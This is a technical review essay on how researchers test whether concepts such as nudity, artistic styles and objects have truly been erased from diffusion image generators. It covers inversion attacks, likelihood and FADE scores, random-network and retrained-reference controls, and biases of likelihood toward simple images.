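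where $\|z_T\|$ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $D=16{,}384$, so the first term is always 15,056. In a random draw the squares average 1, so the norm is close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$ and the NLL is about 23,250 nats. Random draws rarely stray far from this, because the standard deviation of their NLL is only 91.

An array of zeros has the lowest possible NLL, 15,056, so it is the single likeliest input. But when Rusanovsky and colleagues started from zeros with the prompt "cat", the model generated a poor image. It was trained on random draws of noise, which are practically never near zero. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single likeliest sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs.

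The researchers therefore measure how far the noise is from typical draws, and compare that with the same distance for the reference images. If $E$ is the set of images of the erased concept, $R$ the reference set and $\mathcal{N}$ a set of random draws, the relative distance is

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

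The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one collection would have to move to match those in another. A relative distance of 1 means that the noise needed to generate images of the concept is no more unusual than the noise needed for other images. After successful erasure, the relative distance should be large.

The relative distances in the paper make sense only if the distances are squared. In its illustration, the average NLL is 23,200 for random draws, 24,900 for reference images (ordinary photographs), 34,400 for a well-erased concept and 25,900 for a poorly erased one. The last three exceed the random draws by 1,700, 11,200 and 2,700, so dividing each concept's gap by the reference images' gap gives 6.6 and 1.6. The paper reports 43.02 and 2.49, which are close to the squares of those ratios. A relative distance of 2.49 therefore means that the noise for the poorly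 erased concept is about 1.6 times as far from typical as the noise for the reference images.

The NLL also depends only on the norm of the starting noise. An array of all ones has a norm of exactly 128 and the same NLL as a typical draw, even though it is clearly not random. A starting noise could therefore contain a visible picture and still count as likely.

### What the test found

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a kind of fish). They didn't test every method on every concept, which left 42 edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The reference images came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and each image's caption served as the prompt during inversion. The supplement to the published paper gives the averages.

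| Concept | PSNR, unedited model | PSNR, erased models | Relative distance, unedited model | Relative distance, erased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05–34.32 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.29–32.50 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.40–31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
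| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 | 27.17–27.60 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Every erased model reproduced the concept's images well, and no relative distance came near 43.02. The largest was for ESD with parachutes, listed as 2.49 in the main text and 2.43 in the supplement's table, a difference too small to affect the argument. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models have not forgotten the concepts.

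No concept has been erased from the unedited model, yet its relative distance ranges from 0.52 to 2.17, presumably because some kinds of picture need more unusual noise than others. A sensible baseline for an edited model is therefore the unedited model's score on the same concept. Only 9 of the 42 edited models score above this baseline, and 7 of those 9 do so by 0.11 or less.

After ESD erased parachutes, the starting noise for parachute pictures became more typical. Its gap from typical noise, which is roughly the square root of the listed distance, fell from about 670 nats with the unedited model to 620. The ratio rose because the gap for COCO photographs shrank by a larger proportion, from 457 to 399 nats. So even ESD's score on parachutes isn't evidence that parachutes became less likely.

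A ratio can also hide general damage. EraseDiff and Scissorhands (which scrubs the network connections most sensitive to the unwanted data) both made nudity images and COCO photographs need less likely starting noise. The distance for nudity images grew from 536 nats to 1,251 with EraseDiff and 1,446 with Scissorhands, while the distance for COCO photographs grew from 458 to about 1,700 and 1,600. Dividing one distance by the other cancelled most of the change, so the two methods' nudity scores, 0.54 and 0.80, look like the clearest failures to erase. Reporting the two distances separately would avoid this.

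The two sets of images may also differ in more than their subject. Rusanovsky and colleagues follow an existing protocol for collecting images of the concept. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same protocol and describes it as generating the images with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. If Rusanovsky and colleagues did the same, they compared pictures made by that model with real photographs. Such pictures aren't held-out concept images and are probably unusually easy for the original model, which is another reason to compare each score with the unedited model's.

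### How stable are the results?

The same image can have many starting noises. Rusanovsky and colleagues took five images per concept and found at least ten different noises for each. For one image of a garbage truck, they found 1,000, using a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks. The average cosine distance between these noises was 0.71, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

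Many starting noises can lead to nearly the same picture even though the deterministic sampler pairs each noise with one latent, because many slightly different latents decode almost identically. In the experiment with ten noises per image, garbage trucks had an average distance of 0.71 with the unedited model too. The large number of noises probably comes mostly from the decoder, which these edits don't change, so it is weak evidence about what erasure failed to remove.

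The relative distance was higher in this experiment, reaching 6.57 for ESD with Van Gogh's style. The unedited model already scored 4.89, so the higher distance is not clear evidence of partial erasure.

The researchers also tried other inversion methods and another generator. With a second inversion method, the unedited model's relative distance for nudity fell from 1.37 to 1.15. On Flux, a newer transformer model, a version of UCE lowered the relative distance for nudity from 0.76 to 0.57 and raised it for parachutes from 0.59 to 0.75. All of these values fit their conclusion that the concepts remain, but the changes are small and in both directions.

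The inversion settings matter more. Increasing the refinement in the main inversion method lowered the NLL by well over 1,000 nats for several models. For one church picture, it also reduced reconstruction quality from 26.3 to 16.9 dB. The NLL gap between ESD's parachute pictures and its COCO photographs was only about 220 nats, so a tester has to fix the settings in advance and use them for every model.

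### Why likely noise doesn't mean a likely image

The test scores only the starting noise and omits the integral in the probability-flow formula, so it doesn't measure the image's likelihood.

The missing part can contain the entire effect of erasure. Suppose again that an image is a single number, and that churches are the numbers between 4 and 5. The original model generates a church 10% of the time, and its other outputs fall equally often above and below that range. The flow keeps numbers in order in one dimension, so churches come from the middle 10% of the starting noise, between −0.126 and 0.126.

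Now suppose an edit reduces the chance of a church to 0.01%, with the other outputs still split evenly. Churches then come from noise between −0.000125 and 0.000125. This noise is still at the peak of the normal distribution, where the NLL is 0.92, the lowest possible for one number. But the model generates churches 1,000 times less often, so the average log-likelihood of a church has fallen by $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. All of that drop comes from the integral.

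So an edit could make a concept extremely rare and still fail Rusanovsky and colleagues' test. A high relative distance would be more informative if the unedited model scored low on the same images. In the earlier example, where an edit replaced N(2, 1) with N(−2, 1), the starting noise accounted for the whole loss of 8 nats.

Good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because following the probability-flow path from an image to its noise and back returns the same image, apart from numerical error, regardless of what the network has learned. This may be why erasure hardly changed the PSNR in the table.

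### Can inversion succeed without any knowledge?

Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may be too powerful, so they tested it on a scrambled picture. They cut a church picture into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result using a model with churches erased. The starting noise had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact picture, and the reconstruction reached only 15 dB. They take this as a sign that the analysis gives sensible results, because a strange image got less likely noise and a worse reconstruction.

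The difference of 840 nats is about nine times the standard deviation for random draws, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But it comes from one picture, and it compares a church with nonsense. Any network trained on photographs might tell the two apart, even if none of the photographs showed a church. When the researchers put the reconstructed patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% below the original's. They are concerned that a model that copes with such odd images may retain traces of erased concepts. Most of the information about the church may instead have come from the picture the tester supplied.

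The starting noise has as many numbers as the latent, so it can hold that information. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which also uses inversion to test erased models, describes the inverted noise as inherently preserving information about the concept. In one of its tests, an unedited model, which still has the concept, does the inversion, and the erased model only generates. Lu and colleagues comment more generally that searching for an input that brings a concept back often gives only one perspective on whether the model has lost it.

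The inference fails badly in the extreme case of a network that always predicts zero noise. With nothing to subtract, the deterministic sampler only rescales its input at every step. Under the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.4, inversion shrinks the latent to about 7% of its size and generation enlarges it again. Every image is therefore reconstructed perfectly, although the network has learned nothing about images.

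If the latent has a norm of 128, the starting noise has a norm of about 9 and is a faint copy of the picture. Its NLL is around 15,100, about 8,150 nats below that of a typical random draw. The gap is about the same for images of the concept and for reference images, so the relative distance is about 1. Under the paper's interpretation, that ratio would mean this network had forgotten nothing.

Including the missing integral would reveal this. Shrinking 16,384 numbers by a factor of nearly 15 lowers the log-likelihood by about 44,000 nats, which puts the image's NLL at around 59,000. A standard normal distribution over latents, which also contains no information about pictures, would give about 23,000.

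The scores in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* probably don't come from a collapse like this one. Even in the worst case, Scissorhands on nudity, the noise was about 1,450 nats from typical, whereas the collapse would put it 8,150 nats away. Still, the relative distance alone would not have been enough to rule out a collapse.

### The random-network control

Xiang and colleagues ran into a similar failure in practice. Their first method, TINA, inverts images with an empty prompt, so an edit that only blocks the concept's name can't interfere. It also corrects the small errors that build up in ordinary inversion. In the March 2026 *TINA* paper, they call the successful reconstructions proof that visual knowledge of the concept persists.

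In August 2026 the same group published *TINA+*, which tests this reasoning on a randomly initialised network. Because the network is untrained, any recognisable reconstruction is a false positive. They inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, regenerated them, and ran a style classifier or a celebrity detector on the results.

| Inversion method | Recognised as Van Gogh's style | Recognised as Taylor Swift |
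|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a better starting point | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+, which adds an energy constraint | 0% | 0% |

TINA's more accurate inversion produced more false positives than ordinary inversion, at least for Van Gogh. We would expect this if exact inversion can reproduce any image.

The control weakens the first paper's evidence that erased models retain knowledge. TINA reached success rates between 44% and 80% on eight models with Van Gogh's style erased, but it also reached 60% on an untrained network. STEREO, an erasure method designed to resist attacks, had the lowest of the eight rates, 44%, which is below the untrained network's.

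The energy constraint addresses the collapse in the example of the zero-predicting network. Xiang and colleagues use "energy" for the squared norm of the noisy latent. When random noise gradually replaces a picture, the energy follows a predictable course and ends near 16,384. In the untrained network it fell instead, as it would in the example. TINA+ therefore penalises only paths whose energy drops far below the expected course. At the last step, the penalty begins when the norm falls below about 121, while a typical norm is 128.

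### What survives the constraint

With the constraint in place, inversion still recovered erased concepts from trained models. Xiang and colleagues tested eight erasure methods on each of these concepts.

| Erased concept | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 74% | 100% | 92% |
| Church | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Parachute | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Garbage truck | 66% | 90% | 79% |
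| Tench | 64% | 82% | 75% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46% | 74% | 67% |

For Van Gogh's style, the constraint made little difference to the erased models. The rate went from 44% to 46% for STEREO and from 70% to 60% for ESD, while it fell from 60% to 0% for the untrained network. On the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the energy already followed a plausible course, so the penalty had little to correct, and the same is probably true of the erased models. Their success in the first paper therefore wasn't just the artefact seen with the untrained network.

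Inversion also recovered erased concepts far more often than attacks through the prompt did. After erasure with STEREO, five prompt attacks recovered none of three celebrities, while inversion recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%. In a separate experiment, the researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but inversion recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

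How far these success rates can be trusted depends on the false-positive rate. None of the control's 50 pictures was recognised, so that rate is below about 6%, far lower than any of the success rates. But the control covers only Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift. Without the constraint, ordinary inversion gave quite different false-positive rates for those two (48% and 86%), so nudity and everyday objects need their own controls.

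The constraint also applies only to the norm. An array of 16,384 ones would satisfy it at the last step, as would any picture scaled to a norm of 128. Xiang and colleagues did look for structure in the noise using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. For four concepts erased with ESD, the starting noises showed little grouping by concept, but the erased networks' internal activations on those noises formed a clear cluster for each concept.

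They reasonably regard this as consistent with surviving representations of the concepts. But the map could easily fail to show a faint picture spread over thousands of numbers, and the optimisation that produced the noises used the target pictures. Running the same analysis with the untrained network, before and after the constraint, would show whether clusters can appear without knowledge of the concepts.

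An untrained network is also a weak baseline because, unlike an erased model, it lacks even general knowledge of images, such as edges, shadows, stone and sky. A network trained on millions of photographs without churches would probably keep the energy close to its expected values, and it might rebuild a given church using that general knowledge. If it often succeeded, that would mean inversion measures general ability with images, but if it rarely did, the results on erased models would be much stronger evidence of retained knowledge. Neither group inverted images with such a network.

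## Does the erased model assign the same likelihoods as a model never trained on the concept?

The NLL of concept images under an erased model means little without the NLL under a model never trained on the concept. *Moderating the Generalization of Score-based Generative Model* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured both on CIFAR-10, with cars and dogs as the classes to forget. The average NLL of the car and dog images (presumably in bits per dimension) was 3.20 under the original model, 3.21 under a model trained from scratch without those classes, and 4.10 after EraseDiff. The original model was therefore already close to the model trained without cars and dogs, and EraseDiff raised the NLL to 0.89 above that model's.

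This is less surprising given that most of an image's bits describe fine detail, which a model can learn from images of trucks and cats. The difference of 0.01 amounts to about 31 bits per image, but because of rounding it could be anywhere from 0 to 60.

Cho and colleagues turn the comparison with a retain-only model into a single score, called Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE.

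### How FADE compares two models

The tester gives the erased model and the retain-only model the same prompt, such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". For each image that the retain-only model generates, the tester estimates how much more likely the image is under that model than under the erased one. The tester then does the same for the erased model's images with the roles swapped, and adds the two averages:

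$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{retain}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{erased}}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{erased}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{erased}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{retain}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

Each term is a KL divergence, so the score is zero only when the two models generate the same distribution of images for the prompt.

The two terms are sensitive to different failures. Suppose the retain-only model makes brown pictures half the time and blue ones half the time, while the erased model makes brown ones 99.9% of the time. The first term is 2.76 nats, because half of the retain-only model's pictures are blue, which the erased model hardly ever makes. The second is only 0.69 nats, because the erased model makes brown pictures only about twice as often as the retain-only model does.

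Cho and colleagues estimate each log ratio from a weighted difference in denoising losses. For the first term,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{retain}}}{p_{\text{erased}}}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{retain}}(x_t,t)\|^2\Big)\right]$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight that the ELBO gives to step $t$. Both networks receive the same noisy image, and whichever denoises it better counts as the one that finds it more likely. (One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has the two losses the wrong way round, but the formula in its main text is correct.)

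The images should be sampled without guidance, because guidance changes their distribution and the two terms would no longer be KL divergences.

### The assumption about the bound

The approximation assumes that the gap between the bound and the likelihood is similar for the two models. It also assumes that the last denoising step, which the sum leaves out, contributes about equally for both.

The assumption about the gaps is stronger than necessary. The sum of the two terms is still correct if the gap differs between the models by the same amount on both sets of images. For example, if the gap is 60 nats larger for the erased model on both sets, the first term comes out 60 too high and the second 60 too low. However, Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each term before adding them, because sampling noise sometimes makes a term negative. With this 60-nat difference, true terms of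 50 and 50 would be estimated as 110 and −10, and the score would be 120 instead of 100.

Some evidence suggests that differences in the ELBO track differences in likelihood. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) compared the two on CIFAR-10, using the probability-flow equation to compute likelihoods, and found a strong correlation. They warn that unequal gaps between the ELBO and the likelihood could still distort smaller differences. They compared an ordinary model with counterfactual models that lacked one class, so their result supports the unerased model's FADE score more than the score of a model that has just been aggressively edited.

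### The experiment with three painters

Cho and colleagues used *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a collection of pictures for testing unlearning that covers 60 artistic styles and 20 object classes. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the whole collection to get the unerased model. The retain-only models were fine-tuned the same way, but without the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh pictures. They then erased one style at a time from the unerased model with four methods: ESD, EraseDiff, Scissorhands, and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the unwanted content. They computed FADE from denoising losses at 100 evenly spaced noise levels and ran a style classifier on generated images.

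| Model compared with a retain-only model | FADE, Monet | Images classified as Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh | Images classified as Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only, different random seed | 0.27 | 0% | 1.03 | 1.92 | 1% |
| Unerased | 84.4 | 100% | 86.0 | 108.2 | 100% |
| Scissorhands | 171.6 | 23% | 186.2 | 149.2 | 12% |
| ESD | 180.9 | 0% | 176.3 | 209.4 | 0% |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 26% | 213.3 | 216.9 | 74% |
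| EraseDiff | 334.7 | 1% | 341.5 | 327.8 | 2% |

All 12 edits moved the model further from the retain-only model than it was before erasure. None of ESD's images were classified as Monet, but its score was more than twice the unerased model's.

The generated pictures suggest a reason. When asked for a style they were never shown, the retain-only models painted in a wrong but consistent one, such as red and blue watercolours for Monet, and models with different random seeds produced much the same style. ESD and EraseDiff mostly produced pictures with no particular style. Cho and colleagues point out that this could reveal the edit, since anyone could spot a model that produces plain pictures only when asked for Van Gogh.

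Researchers found something similar in language models. When asked for the profession of a fictional author's father, models that had never seen the answer made plausible guesses, such as dermatologist. Models that had unlearned the answer often repeated a single word or said that they didn't know.

The first row of the table sets a very low floor, perhaps too low, because both models started from the same Stable Diffusion weights and were fine-tuned on the same data. Two models trained independently from scratch might differ by much more than 0.27.

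### A distance has no direction

A high FADE score shows that the erased model differs from the reference, but not how it differs. Suppose again that an image is a single number. Given "Monet", the retain-only model samples from the normal distribution N(0, 1), and the unerased model from N(2, 1). When both variances are 1, FADE is the squared distance between the means, so the unerased model scores 4. An edit that moves its mean to −3 overshoots the reference and scores 9. An edit that moves the mean to 3, making the images even more like Monet, also scores 9.

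In the Van Gogh results, SalUn and ESD had nearly the same score (216.9 and 209.4), but the classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 74% of SalUn's images and in none of ESD's. The amount of Van Gogh's style left in their images therefore can't be the main reason both models were so far from the reference.

Damage to the rest of the model can also raise the score, as a follow-up study demonstrates. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, computed FADE for 11 methods on the same three styles. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, averaged 67,370. In their tests of style erasure, it had also stopped producing what unrelated prompts asked for, with an accuracy of 1%, so the huge score mostly reflects a broken generator. UCE averaged 138, the second-best score, although a vision-language model still found the unwanted style in 71% of its images. (The two averages cover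 slightly different styles, because the accuracy tests used cartoons instead of Picasso.)

The paper's own method, *TILDE*, had the best score, 130. It lowers the probability of images that CLIP matches to the concept and is designed to keep the relative probabilities of all other images unchanged. George and colleagues give no score for the unerased model, but it averaged 93 over the three styles in Cho and colleagues' experiment. If the two set-ups are comparable, even the best of the 11 methods left the model further from the reference than it was before erasure.

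For the methods that both studies tested, the results agree reasonably well:

| Method | Average in Cho and colleagues | Average in George and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scissorhands | 169 | 150 |
| ESD | 189 | 200 (ESD-x), 254 (ESD-u) |
| EraseDiff | 335 | 287 |

Scissorhands comes closest to the reference both times, but that doesn't make it the best eraser, because it also damages the other styles. In Cho and colleagues' Monet experiment, the style classifier recognised the requested style in only 45% of Scissorhands' images for the other styles, compared with 75% for ESD, and its FID was worse, at 109.3 against 63.0. These FADE scores don't reflect that damage because they cover only prompts for the erased style. Cho and colleagues note that a tester can also compute FADE on prompts for content the model should keep, which would show this kind of damage.

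### The reference has probably seen Monet

The retain-only models contain information about the three painters because they started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) finds that Stable Diffusion imitates an artist better when its training data includes more of that artist's images, with a first change point at roughly 200 images for version 2.1. Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh each surely have well over 200 among the billions of web images in the training data.

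The retain-only models lack a set of preset styles, which the company Fotor supplied for *UnlearnCanvas*. George and colleagues observe that Fotor's "Van Gogh" pictures differ from the real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition. The reference is therefore a model that never learned Fotor's version of Van Gogh but probably retains the painter's own style. Some of its "wrong" style may come from the real paintings. Cho and colleagues describe wavy backgrounds and cool blues in its images for Van Gogh prompts, which a model that had learned *The Starry Night* might well produce.

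If an edit removed everything the model knew about Van Gogh, including what it learned in pretraining, it would move the model away from this reference, and the edit's FADE score would worsen. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, recommends that researchers always report how they made their reference model and that unlearning not suppress an ability the reference has. By that rule, these experiments test the removal of a fine-tuning set and can't show whether ESD removes a painter from Stable Diffusion.

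The references also differ in what their training data left out. Cho and colleagues excluded all three styles from every retain-only model but erased only one style from each edited model, so the Monet reference was also trained without Picasso and Van Gogh. George and colleagues trained a separate reference for each style, which makes the comparison cleaner.

Fine-tuned references are at least practical to make. Murata and colleagues prepared theirs for 16 *UnlearnCanvas* styles in about 43 hours on one graphics card. For CIFAR-10, they trained every model from scratch, and the ten classes took 207 hours even though the images are tiny.

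### Scoring pictures that show the concept

FADE uses only images that the two models generate, so it can miss knowledge that seldom shows up in the erased model's images. Suppose an erased model matches the retain-only model, except that one image in 10,000 is a Monet. Even if that image were 1,000 nats more likely under the erased model, it would add only 0.1 to the score, less than the difference between two retain-only models. A tester who generated 1,000 images would have a 90% chance of seeing no Monet. But if the tester measured the likelihood of a real Monet under both models, the 1,000-nat difference would be obvious.

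*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) points out that a model can score well on the first term of FADE and still assign noticeable probability to the forgotten region, so the paper adds a separate error measured on the forgotten distribution. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. Measuring closeness to a retrained reference on the questions used in training could reward leftover knowledge, so the paper uses paraphrases that played no part in training or unlearning.

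Murata and colleagues came close to such a test, though with generated pictures of the concepts. They built their erased models to trace which training images had influenced a given picture. They took 2,048 pictures from a CIFAR-10 model trained on all ten classes and asked which class, if left out of training, would lower each picture's ELBO the most. Retrained models provided the correct answers. Editing with ReTrack's objective gave the correct class for 72.7% of the pictures, and editing with ESD's objective gave it for 61.9%. Choosing the class whose training images were most similar to the picture, as measured by CLIP, was right 66.2% of the time. The likelihood changes in the ESD-edited models therefore predicted the effect of retraining less accurately than CLIP similarity did.

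Held-out concept images would also show which model assigns the concept a higher likelihood. The tester would subtract the retain-only model's NLL from the erased model's on the same images. A negative result would mean that the erased model assigns the concept a higher likelihood than a model never trained on it, as leftover knowledge should cause it to do. A positive result would mean that the edit had pushed the likelihood below that of the never-trained model. Jiang and colleagues' figures can be read this way. For handwritten 3s and 7s, the original model's NLL was 0.23 lower than the retrained model's, and EraseDiff's was 0.73 higher.

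However, the original model was trained on their forgotten pictures, which gave it an advantage on those exact pictures. *UnlearnCanvas* has 400 pictures per style, so a tester could keep 100 of the Monet pictures out of all fine-tuning and score every model on those. The test would also be worth repeating with an empty prompt, because FADE's prompts always name the style.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that retraining is the wrong standard, because their retrained models still produced the missing classes. A classifier labelled 14.2% of the retrained CIFAR-10 model's pictures as cars or dogs, compared with 24.6% for the original. Some of the pictures labelled as dogs were probably cats, since cars and dogs should make up only about 20% of the original model's pictures. Jiang and colleagues' own method deliberately makes the forgotten classes very unlikely, with an NLL of up to 5.94 on cars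 and dogs.

The disagreement is about the purpose of erasure. If someone wants their pictures removed from a training set, the right target is the retain-only model, the one that would have existed without those pictures, even if it can still generate something similar. That target may not be enough for someone who wants a model that can't produce nudity, because a model never trained on nudity might still be able to generate it.

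## Which other explanations can a low or high loss have, and which controls rule them out?

Jiang and colleagues' retrained model never saw cars or dogs, but it gave images of them almost the same likelihood as the original model did. A low loss on church photographs therefore doesn't show that a model has learned about churches. A high loss is ambiguous too, because an edit can raise the loss by cutting the link to a prompt or by damaging the whole network. A tester can check most of these explanations by scoring a few more models and sets of photographs.

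### Denoising works on subjects the model never saw

In a density-based test, the network receives the photograph with noise added. When there is little noise, removing it takes hardly any knowledge of the subject. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same true value, so averaging nine of them removes about 89% of the noise variance. Averaging also works on a plain church wall, even for a network that was never trained on images of churches.

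More noise makes denoising harder, but most of the task still isn't specific to the subject. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews evidence that, at moderate and high noise, trained networks make much the same predictions as a denoiser built for a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the training images. That distribution describes how strongly each pair of pixels varies together and contains nothing about churches. The survey also covers work showing that convolutional networks, which process images in small regions, assemble new images as mosaics of local patches from the training data. Such a network could denoise much of a church using patches of stone, sky and windows from pictures of other buildings. Stable Diffusion's network also has attention layers that connect distant parts of the image, so the mosaic account may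 fit it less well.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested whether the denoising loss of a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet could identify photographs of textures, which were not in its training data. The loss failed badly, and the model often reconstructed the noised textures accurately. The noisiest examples were at step 147 of 249, which leaves only about 3% of the signal variance under that model's usual schedule. The loss was better at identifying iNaturalist wildlife photographs. So the loss can be sensitive to unfamiliar subjects, but a tester can't assume this for any given concept.

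The inversion tests had only an untrained network for comparison. *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes close to providing the missing control. It used a model trained only on dog faces to invert and regenerate pictures of dogs and other subjects. The mean absolute error was 0.073 for dogs, 0.073 for human faces, 0.074 for churches and 0.067 for galaxies, so the model rebuilt subjects absent from its training data about as well as dogs.

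Churches were still improbable under the model, which always produced dogs from ordinary random noise. When the researchers added randomness to the sampling steps, a reconstructed human face gradually turned into something like a dog. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. The starting noise may still show that a subject is unfamiliar, since a simple classifier could tell the starting noise of churches from that of dogs with 99% accuracy.

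*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) studied generative adversarial networks, which build a picture from a much shorter list of numbers. When a generator trained on bedrooms reconstructed a dining table with a white tablecloth, the table looked like a bed with a white sheet. The paper took objects that disappeared from reconstructions to be concepts the generator couldn't represent. That inference doesn't hold for diffusion models, because their starting noise is as large as the image and can encode almost any picture.

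### Likelihood favours simple pictures

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that gives exact likelihoods, on one collection of images and used it to score images from another, with lower scores for more likely images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST contains images of clothes.

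| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles, by about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

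The table also suggests that it is better to compare two models on the same images than two sets of images under one model, which gave the wrong answer about what the model had learned. On the house numbers, the model trained on them correctly came out ahead of the one trained on CIFAR-10, by about 1,000 bits per image.

Diffusion models also assign higher likelihood to images with less detail. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found that blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blur raised it more. They also built a sampler that targets high-likelihood images. Depending on the settings, it produced blurry pictures or cartoon-like drawings, all more likely than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. A tester who saw such a model give cartoons a high likelihood could easily conclude,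 wrongly, that it had learned about them in training.

In the same study, an image's likelihood had a 97% correlation with how much it compressed as a PNG file. The images included very heavily blurred copies, which probably inflated that figure. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, used ordinary CIFAR-10 images and still found a rank correlation of 0.76 between a diffusion model's likelihoods and how well the images compressed as JPEG files.

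They then retrained three other kinds of model on a single complex image. iGPT and Glow still ranked the CIFAR-10 test images almost as before, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.96, but PixelCNN++ did not (0.13). The ranking can therefore have little to do with what the training images show. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with a diffusion model.

Tiny changes to the pictures can also affect likelihood. Glow no longer assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers after Lu, Hao and Chen added faint noise to them. Their paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but its other figures fit only if 0.0064 is the standard deviation, which would be less than two grey levels out of 255.

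Image content also affects likelihood in larger collections. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) reports that on ImageNet, sparse and simple scenes have the highest likelihoods and dense, textured ones the lowest. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) found that greyscale pictures formed a separate high-likelihood group. But *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports a model that gave sharper pictures higher likelihoods than blurry ones, so the direction of the bias can vary.

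In a test of erasure, pictures of parachutes against a clear sky will therefore probably have a lower loss than pictures of garbage trucks in a busy street, whatever the model has learned about either. Old black-and-white photographs of churches could have an unusually high likelihood for the same reason. Even without such differences, a broad concept can have a lower density than a narrow one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, the average dog breed is 100 times rarer than the average cat breed, so a model that has learned the breeds accurately will assign a much lower likelihood to a given dog than to a given cat.

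Subtracting the loss with a prompt from the loss without one should cancel much of the bias, since a plain background lowers both. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranked ImageNet photographs by a score that combines their likelihoods with and without the class label. When the label had little weight, the top-ranked photographs of hammerhead sharks had simple compositions. With more weight, they included more complex scenes and features typical of the class. At the highest weight, a picture that seems to show a great white shark with digitally added teeth fell nearly to the bottom. These are only a few examples, and after erasure the same subtraction would mainly measure whether the model still responds to the concept's name.

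### A low loss can coexist with almost no generation

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that samples from a good model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Nearly all its samples are worthless, but its density for any image is at least 1% of the good model's, so its log-likelihood is at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, lower than the good model's.

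Denoising would hardly get worse either. Suppose the good model makes a church photograph 1,000 nats more likely than the white-noise model does. The odds that the photograph came from the good model are then about $e^{995}$ to 1, even though 99% of the mixture's samples are white noise. The mixture therefore predicts nearly the same noise as the good model, except when the photograph is so noisy that it could have come from either model.

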